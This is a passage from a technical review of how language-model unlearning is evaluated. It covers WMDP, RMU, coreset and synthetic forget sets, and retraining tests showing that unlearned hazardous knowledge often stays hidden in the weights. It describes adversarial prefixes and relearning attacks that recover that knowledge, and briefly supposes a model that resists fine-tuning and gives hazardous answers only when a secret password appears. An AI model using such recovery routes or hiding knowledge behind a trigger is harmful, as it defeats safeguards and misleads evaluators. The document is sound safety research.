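When Thaker and colleagues trained the classifier on the forget corpora instead, it sorted the exam questions no better than chance, even though Hu and colleagues found that the biology papers share vocabulary with nearly all of the biology answers. Research papers and code documentation probably look so unlike four-choice questions that the classifier learned features the questions don't have. The corpora and the exam therefore differ in form as well as content, and counting shared words measures only content.

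Splitting the exam into training and test questions makes the test easier because it removes the difference in form between training and test material. Questions on both sides have the same layout and the same authors. They may also test overlapping facts, which is why a later experiment with WMDP questions used a deduplicated set. A split would not have exposed ECO's shortcut either, which appeared only when the questions were presented differently. The line about the topic would have preceded both the training and the test questions, so the classifier would have worked on both.

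Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, so no unlearning method could have used them. Zephyr scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, from which Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The result supports the important assumption that forgetting extends from the milder questions to the more dangerous ones. But they tested only one model, and with 122 questions an accuracy of 31% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The private questions also came from the same project, with the same four-choice format and the same assumptions about how an attack would proceed, and quite possibly from the same papers, some of which are in the forget corpus. If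 the public exam has a flaw, such as wrong options that are easy to rule out, or if RMU depends on vocabulary that these writers favour, the private questions will have the same problem and the two scores will still agree. Questions written by specialists outside the project, based on other sources and asked without answer options, would be a much stronger check.

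## Small, machine-written and misaligned forget sets

Li and colleagues kept both the WMDP corpora and the test fixed, so we can't tell from a low score which property of the documents caused it. Later researchers kept the test but shrank the forget set, had a language model write it, or deliberately left facts out of it. The further forgetting spreads beyond the documents in the forget set, the less their exact contents should matter.

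### Thirty articles instead of 600

The WMDP corpora hold about 25,000 articles, but the standard RMU run uses only the first 600 in each subject. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 30 of the 600 (5%) at random and repeated the draw five times. They found that on WMDP these random samples were coresets, meaning small subsets that can replace the full dataset.

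| Exam and method | Accuracy before | After, 600 articles | After, 30 articles | Removed, 600 | Removed, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 86% | 93% |
| Biology, NPO | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 98% | 94% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% | 93% | 91% |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8% | 65% | 60% |

Scores with 30 articles had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points across draws, so the differences between 30 and 600 articles are mostly within that variation. Accuracy on MMLU differed by less than two points. Choosing the articles by three more elaborate methods did no better than choosing them at random.

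The small sets worked only with more passes through the data. RMU normally passes through the 600 articles once, but Pal and colleagues ran it 20 times through 30 articles, so the model still processed 600. RMU also came close to its full effect with six articles and 100 passes, while NPO needed about 30 articles. Six articles can contain the answers to only a small part of an exam with 1,273 biology questions, so RMU must have affected many facts that were not in its forget set.

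MUSE's verbatim test for the Harry Potter novels takes passages from the whole text, so when a method runs on only 5% of it, most of the test passages are held out. Verbatim recall still fell from 99.6 to 4.0 with RMU and to zero with NPO, both well below the 14.3 of the model retrained without the novels. Scores on questions about retained text also dropped sharply, from 67.0 to 54.6 with RMU and to 36.2 with NPO, whereas the retrained model scored 74.5. On the News corpus, the results were erratic. With RMU on 5% of the articles, the score on questions about forgotten text averaged 13, with a standard deviation of 17 between draws, compared with 55 for the full set. The claim that using 5% loses nothing therefore holds much better for WMDP than for MUSE.

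### Losing a subject or reacting to its words

The low WMDP exam score has two possible explanations. RMU and NPO may damage something that all the model's biosecurity knowledge depends on, in which case forgetting does generalize from 30 papers to the field. Or the model may learn to fail when the subject's vocabulary appears, without losing the knowledge.

Pal and colleagues tested whether keywords could explain this. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out every word in the small forget sets related to biology, chemistry or disease, then ran RMU on those words alone, in their original order, for 300 passes. This produced most of the drop on the biology exam. With only its keywords left, a sentence saying that *Escherichia coli* is the most common pathogen in urine cultures becomes a string of terms that no longer states the fact. The same terms also recur across papers, so a random 5% of the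 articles contained about 14% of the keywords in the full set.

The unlearned models' output also looks more like a breakdown than a lack of knowledge. Given the start of a biology passage, they continued with stray symbols or kept repeating "were, and, were". A model that had never been trained on the subject would presumably write fluent sentences with mistakes.

Recovery experiments are more direct evidence. The researchers put an adversarial prefix, a string of text optimised to recover forgotten knowledge, in front of the exam questions. Accuracy on biology rose from 28.0% to 48.7% for the model unlearned on 30 articles, and from 30.5% to 52.3% for the one unlearned on 600. A prefix can't give a model knowledge of virology, so more than half of the accuracy RMU had removed must have depended on knowledge still in the weights. The researchers also trained NPO-unlearned models further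 on up to 600 school maths problems or news items, neither of which covers the exam material, and the models recovered part of their exam performance.

These results support the vocabulary reading, as does Thaker and colleagues' finding that a single mention of SARS-CoV-2 among the answer options disrupts an RMU model. But they don't prove that nothing was removed. Neither attacked model recovered its original score of 64.7%, and nobody knows whether a better attack would have done so. The small sets also seem to have the same kind of effect as the full set. When Pal and colleagues mixed the weights of two such models in various proportions, the mixtures all scored about the same on the exam, with only slight differences for the smallest sets.

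After further training, the models unlearned on small sets in some runs recovered faster and further than those unlearned on the full corpus, most clearly when the extra training was on maths and the test was on biology. A developer who releases the weights would therefore have a reason to use the full corpus, even though it shows no benefit on the exam.

The keyword result also has a practical use. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) weight the unlearning loss towards words the model is unsure how to predict, such as names. They report stronger forgetting with less damage than earlier weighting schemes.

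### Textbooks written by a language model

A developer may have no specialists to assemble a corpus on a new subject. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead. The developer supplies only the name of the subject, and the model writes the corpus in three steps.

1. It lists ten subfields.
2. For each subfield it lists 20 topics at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800 topics.
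3. It writes five textbook chapters on each topic, 4,000 in all.

The researchers then cut the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

They tested it on biosecurity and cybersecurity with the WMDP exam, and on the Harry Potter novels with a four-choice quiz. The models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the methods were RMU, a related method called representation rerouting (RR), and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). For comparison, they used the WMDP corpora or excerpts from the novels, a plain list of key facts from GPT-4o-mini, and passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of large web datasets.

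Each run's score is half the percentage drop in exam accuracy minus half the percentage loss in general ability. A run that brings Mistral's biology accuracy down to chance without reducing its general ability scores about 31. The same result on cybersecurity scores only 20, because the model starts with much lower accuracy there. Scores can therefore be compared within a subject but not between subjects. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and method.

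| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP corpus or excerpts from the novels | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Textbook, all three steps | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Textbook, chapters written directly | 14.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| List of key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |
| Filtered web text | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbooks as comparable to the expert corpora. This is generous to the biosecurity textbook, since the expert corpus did better in five of the six combinations of method and model. With RMU on Llama, the expert corpus lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, a removal score of 94%, and the textbook only to 49.2%, a removal score of 47%. The cybersecurity textbook's lead comes from a single combination, RR on Mistral, in which the expert corpus severely damaged the model's ability to do school maths. Without that combination, the expert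 corpus is slightly ahead.

The textbook beat the novels themselves in all six combinations. One likely reason is that a novel consists largely of ordinary English, which a method can't suppress without harming the model. RMU run on the excerpts cut Llama's score on school maths from 75% to 21%, whereas RMU run on the textbook cut it only to 73%. The textbook also states facts outright, and the quiz tests knowledge of facts. The quiz doesn't test whether using the textbook would stop a model reciting the novels. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the Harry Potter results contain errors. In two of the six combinations, the paper reports identical accuracies for the textbook and the excerpts but different overall scores.

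Zhu and colleagues single out diversity, which they measured with Self-BLEU, a score that is high when the texts in a collection share many phrases. Leaving out the list of topics raised Self-BLEU for the biosecurity textbook from 0.76 to 0.88 and lowered the unlearning score from 17.8 to 13.5. Leaving out the audience levels and subfields as well made the text even more repetitive, but the unlearning score hardly changed. Diversity also seemed to help with Harry Potter, while the four cybersecurity versions all scored about 17. The evidence is thus positive in two of the three subjects. Even there, the effect of varied wording can't be separated from that of covering more topics, because the steps that add one also add the other.

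This is consistent with the coreset effect, where almost any 30 articles would do, because RMU's runs here used at most 100 batches of four sentences, or 400 of the 20,000. In both studies a small sample was enough if it came from suitable material. The list of key facts was not suitable, since training on it with RMU left Llama's biology accuracy at 71.2%, which is no forgetting.

The procedure still needs an exam to choose the training settings. For every forget set, the researchers tried many settings and kept the three with the best combined score, which includes the exam result. A developer who wanted to remove a subject that has no exam could generate the textbook but would have no comparable way to choose the settings.

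In a smaller experiment with RR, the models wrote the textbooks themselves. Mistral's worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, but Llama did worse with its own biosecurity textbook. An advantage of having a model write its own forget set is that the set should contain fewer facts the model doesn't know, but Zhu and colleagues don't test this.

### Facts left out and facts never learned

A real removal request, unlike a TOFU forget set, can omit facts the model knows and include others it never learned. *Confess What You Know* reproduces both mistakes under controlled conditions. It also tests unlearning only some of the facts about an author, an experiment TOFU seemed to lack.

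They chose 20 TOFU authors and took three groups of five questions about each. They trained Llama-2-7B on the first two groups and on everything about the other 180 authors, but not on the third group. They then ran gradient ascent with two removal requests, one covering only the first group and one covering the first and third. Neither request included the second group. The table gives the probability of the correct answer after 36 steps, when both requests had produced about the same amount of forgetting.

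| Questions | Before unlearning | Request omits known facts | Request also adds unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.442 | 0.410 |
| Known but omitted | 0.996 | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| The other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.749 | 0.485 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.006 |

The omitted facts did become less probable, by about a quarter with the first request. This was general damage rather than forgetting that spread to the rest of the author's life, because facts about the other 180 authors, which nobody wanted to remove, became less probable by the same amount. Forgetting did not spread even though TOFU's questions about one author overlap, which should have made spreading easier. The omitted questions also concern the same named person, so the name alone did not trigger suppression the way biological vocabulary seems to with RMU.

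The researchers explain the pattern with the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises a loss fastest. Gradient ascent moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along the gradient $g_F$ of the forget-set loss. The loss on any other set of questions $D$, whose gradient is $g_D$, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. To isolate forgetting about the author, they subtracted the change for the retained authors from the change for the omitted facts. The result stayed near zero throughout unlearning. The formula is exact only for very small steps, but the probabilities in the table come from direct measurement and agree with it.

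The second mistake, putting unknown facts in the forget set, barely helped the model forget the known ones but lowered the probability of correct answers about the retained authors from 0.75 to 0.49. The gradient of the unknown facts overlapped with the gradient of the retained authors far more than the gradient of the known facts did. According to the researchers, an unknown fact gives the method nothing specific to erase, so the method weakens whatever the model uses to answer such questions in general. The harm was smaller in the text the model wrote, whose word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors was 0.63 with the unknown facts and 0.71 without them.

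Each group has only 100 questions, and this part of the study used one model, one method and facts added by fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues suspect that their coreset effect depends on closely related forget texts and would shrink if the texts were independent. The details of an invented life are much closer to independent than papers about viruses, and forgetting did not spread between them. This result fits their suspicion, although they tested RMU and NPO rather than plain gradient ascent.

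The proposed remedy, CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"), builds the forget set from the model's own output. It prompts the model five times with only the name of the person to be forgotten and collects the claims in the responses. GPT-4o breaks these into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. CONFS also asks the model follow-up questions, such as the publication year of a book by the person that the model has named. GPT-4o then turns the facts into questions. The model answers each question five times, and CONFS drops the question if most of the new answers contradict the stored one.

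The evaluation used TOFU's original questions, which CONFS had not been given. With gradient ascent, CONFS lowered the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.99 to 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the original questions and 0.54 for questions that a language model wrote by free recall. The probability of the retained answers was 0.62 with CONFS, 0.33 with the original questions and 0.53 with the free-recall questions. With gradient difference, the original questions gave better forgetting and better retention than CONFS.

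CONFS reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. The researchers counted 54% of the facts in its forget request as absent from the data the model had learned, compared with 68% and 91% for the two rival constructions. Some of these will be stable mistakes, which CONFS deliberately keeps because the model would repeat them to a user. CONFS also leaves out facts that the model doesn't produce when prompted, and forgetting didn't spread to omitted facts with any of the three constructions.

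### Finding the text behind a song

A copyright holder who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the lyrics, but the model may have learned them from many other places. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched part of a training corpus for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching text in at least 147 documents. On the web, the lyrics appear in a program file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review. Even new songs can overlap with older text. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a corpus assembled before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

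The CleanSlate benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books, mostly out of copyright. A passage is extractable if the model, given 100 characters of a work, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. Each unlearning request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. Unlearning should make their passages unextractable without changing the model's recall of other works or removing factual knowledge of the content, such as where Harry Potter sleeps at the Dursleys' house.

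The researchers built forget sets in two ways. The realistic way was to search large text corpora for passages that resemble the requested works, with a standard keyword search or exact matching. The other was to use the test passages themselves, which makes the evaluation same-item testing. They ran SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on both kinds of forget set. UNDIAL trains a model towards its own predictions, with the actual next word made less likely. The table gives averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using one of the keyword searches.

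| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
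| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The quality of a forget set can't be judged apart from the unlearning method that uses it. The forget sets produced by search appeared useless with SimNPO, but UNDIAL achieved almost complete suppression with the same text. Part of the difference between search results and test passages may also come from the sizes of the sets, because a larger set means more training steps.

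None of the combinations was selective. Even unlearning on the exact test passages, which contain only the requested works, made the model forget most other songs and books. Forgetting spread far past the target, which is the opposite of the usual generalization gap. Jha and colleagues attribute the losses to text that many works share. But UNDIAL nearly eliminated recitation without harming general ability, which could also mean that it weakened the model's tendency to recite anything. The benchmark has no test that distinguishes the two explanations.

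The models mostly kept their factual knowledge. With the test passages as the forget set, accuracy on questions about the content of the works fell by an average of 2.6 points under UNDIAL and 9.6 under SimNPO. Most of the SimNPO drop came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which lost 21.9 points.

The threshold may make the damage to other works look worse than it is. A hundred characters make about 25 tokens, so a probability of 0.001 for the passage corresponds to an average of about 0.76 per token. If the average falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the passage's probability drops from 0.0038 to 0.0008, and it stops counting as extractable. The benchmark's counts don't distinguish this small loss of confidence from a complete loss of the lyrics.

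## Splitting independent facts: retraining on some and testing on others

An unlearned model may fail a question because its weights no longer contain the fact, or because it no longer produces a fact that its weights still contain. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on most of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the model recovers facts that were not in the retraining data, its weights must still have contained them after unlearning.

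Researchers had retrained unlearned models before, often to count how many steps or examples it took to bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows what count would distinguish recovering hidden knowledge from learning it afresh.

### What the test facts are held out from

Deeb and Roger call the retraining facts T and the test facts V. Their procedure has five steps.

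1. They divide the facts into five equal parts. Four parts make up T and the fifth is V.
2. They run an unlearning method on T and V together.
3. They measure the model's accuracy on V.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
5. They measure its accuracy on V again.

The test facts are included in the unlearning but held out from the retraining, so the result measures something different from a plain held-out test.

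| Test | Unlearned | Retrained on | Tested on | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-item test | T and V | – | V | The method did not suppress the facts it ran on |
| Plain held-out test | T | – | V | Forgetting did not spread to other facts |
| Deeb and Roger's test | T and V | T | V | The method hid the facts instead of removing them |

A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, RMU lowers scores on WMDP questions that it never trained on, but it fails Deeb and Roger's test.

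Retraining on T should bring back V only if the weights still hold V. An unlearning method may hide facts through a general change, such as making the model tend to fail on certain kinds of questions. Retraining reverses that change for T, and the reversal should extend to V because the same unlearning run covered both. If the weights no longer hold V, the retrained model will try to answer questions about V and get them wrong.

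Deeb and Roger define complete removal with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

If unlearning fully removed a fact, the unlearned weights would show no predictable difference had the true year been 1949 instead of 1948. Accuracy on the held-out facts V, after retraining on the others, is a practical substitute for measuring how much information remains in the weights. High accuracy shows that information survived, but low accuracy may only mean that retraining failed to recover it.

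### Four sets of independent facts

The test works only if the facts in T reveal nothing about those in V. Challenger's launch date, for example, reveals the date of the disaster. If T included the first date and V the second, a model that had truly lost the second could work it out after retraining, and would seem to have been hiding it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to fine-tuning tests in general. When the retraining data overlaps with the forget set, even a model that has never seen the forget set may learn part of it.

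Deeb and Roger therefore looked for facts that nobody could work out from the other facts and the rest of the training data. They built four datasets, each with five parts of 157 four-choice questions, so T has 628 questions and V has 157.

| Dataset | Example | How they kept the facts independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | They used major events of the 20th century, where one date says little about another |
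| MMLU | A dynamometer wattmeter's moving coil needs a circuit of high resistance | They regrouped the exam's subjects into ten categories with little in common, four for T, one for V and five for the retain set |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | They removed skill questions and near-duplicates |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | They generated the names and years at random |

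The model already knows much of the first three from pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. It learns the birthdays through fine-tuning just before the experiment.

WMDP needed the most work. Some of its questions share a template, such as those asking for the output of a program, and some pairs ask the same thing, such as two questions on what "grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant. Deeb and Roger removed these skill questions with a keyword search. They then used a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers to find and discard questions that were too similar. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. A strict similarity threshold was safer, even though most of the questions it removed were not really duplicates. The researchers also read the most similar remaining pairs, which did not seem to be about the same facts.

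To check the birthdays for leakage, Deeb and Roger ran a control experiment in which they took a model that had never learned any of them, trained it on T and tested it on V. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Part of that excess probably comes from picking the best of many runs, which would put even a pure guesser above 25%. They report no such control for the other datasets, and one would be hard to make because it needs a capable model that has never read about the 20th century. For those datasets, independence depends on how the questions were chosen and filtered.

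They also checked that the test detects facts known to be hidden. They fine-tuned a model on birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so the first half still held all of them. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's facts instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on T brought it back to 83%, even though the hiding was selective.

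### How much came back

The main experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers. The last method turns each wrong option into a plain statement and trains the model on it in the ordinary way. The researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For the retraining, they tried six learning rates, recorded accuracy after each of six passes through T, and kept the attacker's best result, averaged over two choices of V.

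Their summary measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

Retraining the original model too ensures that any general benefit of the extra training, such as practice with the question format, appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. Making the unlearning stronger didn't help much. With RMU on the Years dataset, the researchers raised the strength until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. They got a similar result with the RMU model that Li and colleagues released alongside WMDP.

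The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a model that has lost all the knowledge and guesses has a recovery rate of 38%, not zero. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 57%, which is about 80% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

Deeb and Roger put the sampling error of each accuracy at no more than about 5.5 points either way, based on 314 test answers from two runs. The recovery rate is a ratio of two such accuracies, so it is less certain. If the two errors are independent, a rate near 88% has a margin of about 11 points, so a single rate of 88% is barely distinguishable from full recovery. The margin is far too small for that rate to be consistent with successful removal.

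### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

On the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers, though still high for RMU. The original model answers nearly every birthday question correctly, so a recovery rate below 35% corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 35%, close to the 31.2% of the model that never learned the birthdays. The first two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

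This finding reversed an earlier one. The first version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays, and with that version retraining did recover the facts. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger corrected the data and reran the experiments. In his Alignment Forum summary of the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger concludes that unlearning synthetic facts a model has just learned is probably not a reliable way to evaluate unlearning. He adds that they saw the problem in only one dataset.

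TOFU and MUSE both insert their target knowledge by fine-tuning, so the result applies to them. A method that removes an invented author's birthplace, learned in fine-tuning, may only hide what a model learned about viruses in pretraining. *SoK* (2025), a survey, also points out that models tend to lose recently learned material during any further training, so a lower score on the forget set may owe little to the unlearning method. The choice of benchmark may also change which methods look best. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), ordinary unlearning methods seemed to do better on fine-tuned facts, and methods designed to edit a stored fact seemed to do better on pretrained ones.

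In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text, comparing their knowledge of real faces and landmarks with their knowledge of matched invented ones learned by fine-tuning. With NPO, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

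They also give a theoretical argument. If fine-tuning added the knowledge, returning to the weights from before the fine-tuning removes it at no cost to what the model knew then. Pretrained knowledge offers no such starting point. Suppose the score on the target must fall by $\gamma$, and that moving the weights by one unit changes the score by at most $K$. The weights must then move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that the model is nearly optimal on other knowledge, so that a move of length $d$ improves it by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and damages it by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2$. When the required move is long enough for the damage to outweigh the improvement, the loss of other knowledge is at least

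$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

The argument depends on the assumption that every change to the weights does damage that grows with the square of its size. Chew and colleagues call this assumption strong, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The part about fine-tuned knowledge is more secure, but it shows only that a solution without damage exists, not that an unlearning method will find it.

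Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, repeated the retraining test with the same datasets and proportions. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. KUnBR, their own method, takes the blocks of layers that react most strongly to the forget set, puts them back into the original model and repeats the unlearning on them there.

| Method | Birthdays, unlearned | Birthdays, retrained | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, retrained | Years, unlearned | Years, retrained |
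|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.3% | – | 65.6% | – | 63.2% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 25.9% | 50.6% |
| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% | 30.5% | 62.4% | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| Random incorrect answers | 61.7% | 73.8% | 26.2% | 52.2% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% | 29.9% | 64.9% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| KUnBR | 36.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% | 38.8% | 25.9% | 36.0% |

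The WMDP and Years columns support Deeb and Roger's main result, since accuracy with the older methods mostly returned to near its original level. The birthday columns fit less well. Gradient difference and random incorrect answers ended at 80% and 74%, far above what a recovery rate under 35% allows. They had reached only 65% and 62% before retraining, so in these runs they had never fully removed the facts. On a second model, Zephyr-7B, both methods left about a third of the birthday answers correct, and retraining raised accuracy to about 47%, roughly half of the original 96%. On Llama, gradient ascent reduced birthday accuracy to chance, but retraining restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuned facts therefore seem easier to remove than pretrained ones with some methods and settings, but they aren't always removed.

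### The form of the forget data

Deeb and Roger normally unlearn plain statements that GPT-4o writes from multiple-choice questions, then retrain and test the model with multiple-choice questions. For example, the model unlearns "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975" and later chooses among four years. If a method suppressed only the exact wording, the model would therefore score high on V even before retraining.

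Deeb and Roger also varied the form of the forget data on the deduplicated WMDP. Plain statements gave the best balance across methods. Gradient difference did best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget data was on a related subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU's forgetting may generalize more widely.

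This comparison is the closest their study comes to a plain held-out test, though it covers only one dataset and one model. It agrees with the evidence from WMDP that RMU responds to the subject of a text. RMU's wider effect did not make its forgetting last, since retraining on T recovered pretrained facts from RMU models as it did from the others.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that the number of examples needed for relearning depends on the formats of the unlearning and relearning data. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore underestimate how much information it retains.

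### Where the test stops working

Independent facts are scarce. Filtering WMDP removed three-quarters of the questions, and a developer working on a narrower subject might have too few left to split. Closely connected knowledge, such as the plot of a novel, would be especially hard to divide.

Skills are hard to split for the same reason, and Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. Roger argues that much of a skill is still removable information, such as the syntax of Python. That might help a developer remove the skill, but it doesn't help an evaluator split it into independent parts, because every Python program uses the same syntax. Skills also vary widely in how readily a model forgets them.

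Low recovery also does not prove removal. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that restoring the facts in T would not restore those in V. Worse, Roger writes, a model could resist fine-tuning and give hazardous answers only when the prompt contains a secret password. Retraining would then recover nothing, even though the information was still there. He doubts that any model can resist a well-equipped attacker for long. RepNoise, a method designed to block harmful fine-tuning, failed in Deeb and Roger's experiments once they tried enough learning rates. The test therefore takes a lot of work, because a failed attack is weak evidence of removal until the evaluator has searched widely for a better one.

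Not every developer needs complete removal. For a company that serves a model through a website, it might be enough that nobody can extract the facts with prompts. Deeb and Roger prefer the stricter standard because people have repeatedly overestimated how hard it is to extract facts this way.

### Newer methods under the same test

Since 2025, several groups have designed unlearning methods to survive retraining. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness of existing methods to the directions in which a model's activations vary most, which many texts share. These methods mostly change activations along those directions, and retraining on similar material quickly reverses the changes. The paper's technique excludes those directions from the calculation, so that unlearning acts on less common ones. The table compares RMU with the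 paper's strongest combination of techniques on Llama 3.1 8B, using an 80/20 split of T and V.

| Facts | Original | RMU, unlearned | RMU, retrained | New combination, unlearned | New combination, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

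The new combination scored barely above guessing after the retraining, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1%, whereas RMU lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Each V contains at most a fifth of a filtered dataset, so differences of a few points between the newer variants mean little, but the advantage over RMU is much larger.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar diagnosis. The strongest combination that Xiao and colleagues tested includes two techniques that Sondej and Yang published in 2025. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU and MUSE because fine-tuned facts might exaggerate a method's robustness. From the deduplicated WMDP they kept 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions with short answers, unlearned paraphrases of all of them, retrained on half and tested on the other half. Across their datasets, RepSelect reduced the post-retraining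 probability of the forgotten answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did. The ratio is large partly because all methods had to stop once they had disturbed the model slightly, and under that limit most of the older ones caused almost no forgetting. The researchers also averaged the best 10 of 30 trials, chosen by the same score they report, though the advantage remained for the median trial.

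They also tried the split without changing any weights, by putting five retraining questions and their answers into the prompt. On biology with Llama 3.1 8B, an NPO model's score on the other questions rose from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517, while the RepSelect model's score stayed at 0.001. An ordinary user with a few correct answers could therefore undo NPO's unlearning.

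*Erase or Hide?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model to unlearn facts from the FaithUn dataset until it answered no questions about them correctly, then retrained it on only a tenth of those facts. In the worst case, accuracy on the other nine-tenths rose above 60%. How much of this increase came from hidden knowledge depends on how independent the facts are.

### Splits without retraining on the same facts

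Other studies unlearn only part of the material. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) divides each forgotten TOFU author's 20 questions in half. The defender unlearns one half, and the attacker then trains the model on the other half and is scored on that same half. This measures how hard it is to teach the model more about an author after unlearning, not whether forgetting spread to the remaining facts. The paper cautions that the split does not establish generalization to unseen authors or to facts with a different meaning.

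Chew and colleagues ran a plain held-out test on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. For each subject, the method unlearns five examples and the evaluator tests the model on ten others. The examples are deliberately dependent because a model that has forgotten Tokyo Tower should fail to recognize it from any angle. Forgetting carried over much less well when a picture showed the subject than when the text named it. Chew and colleagues accept testing on the unlearned item itself when the target is one exact string, such as a password or a card number.

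The results also depend heavily on the form of the question. On unseen pictures, RMU cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the question named the subject in words, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect it to the picture. Gradient difference suppressed both kinds of question, but it also lowered accuracy by 30 points on pictures of subjects that the model was supposed to keep.

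## Novels and fan fiction: testing on text derived from the forget set

The facts in a novel are too closely connected to split up as Deeb and Roger's test requires. Jia and colleagues keep the forget set whole and test on other text derived from it.

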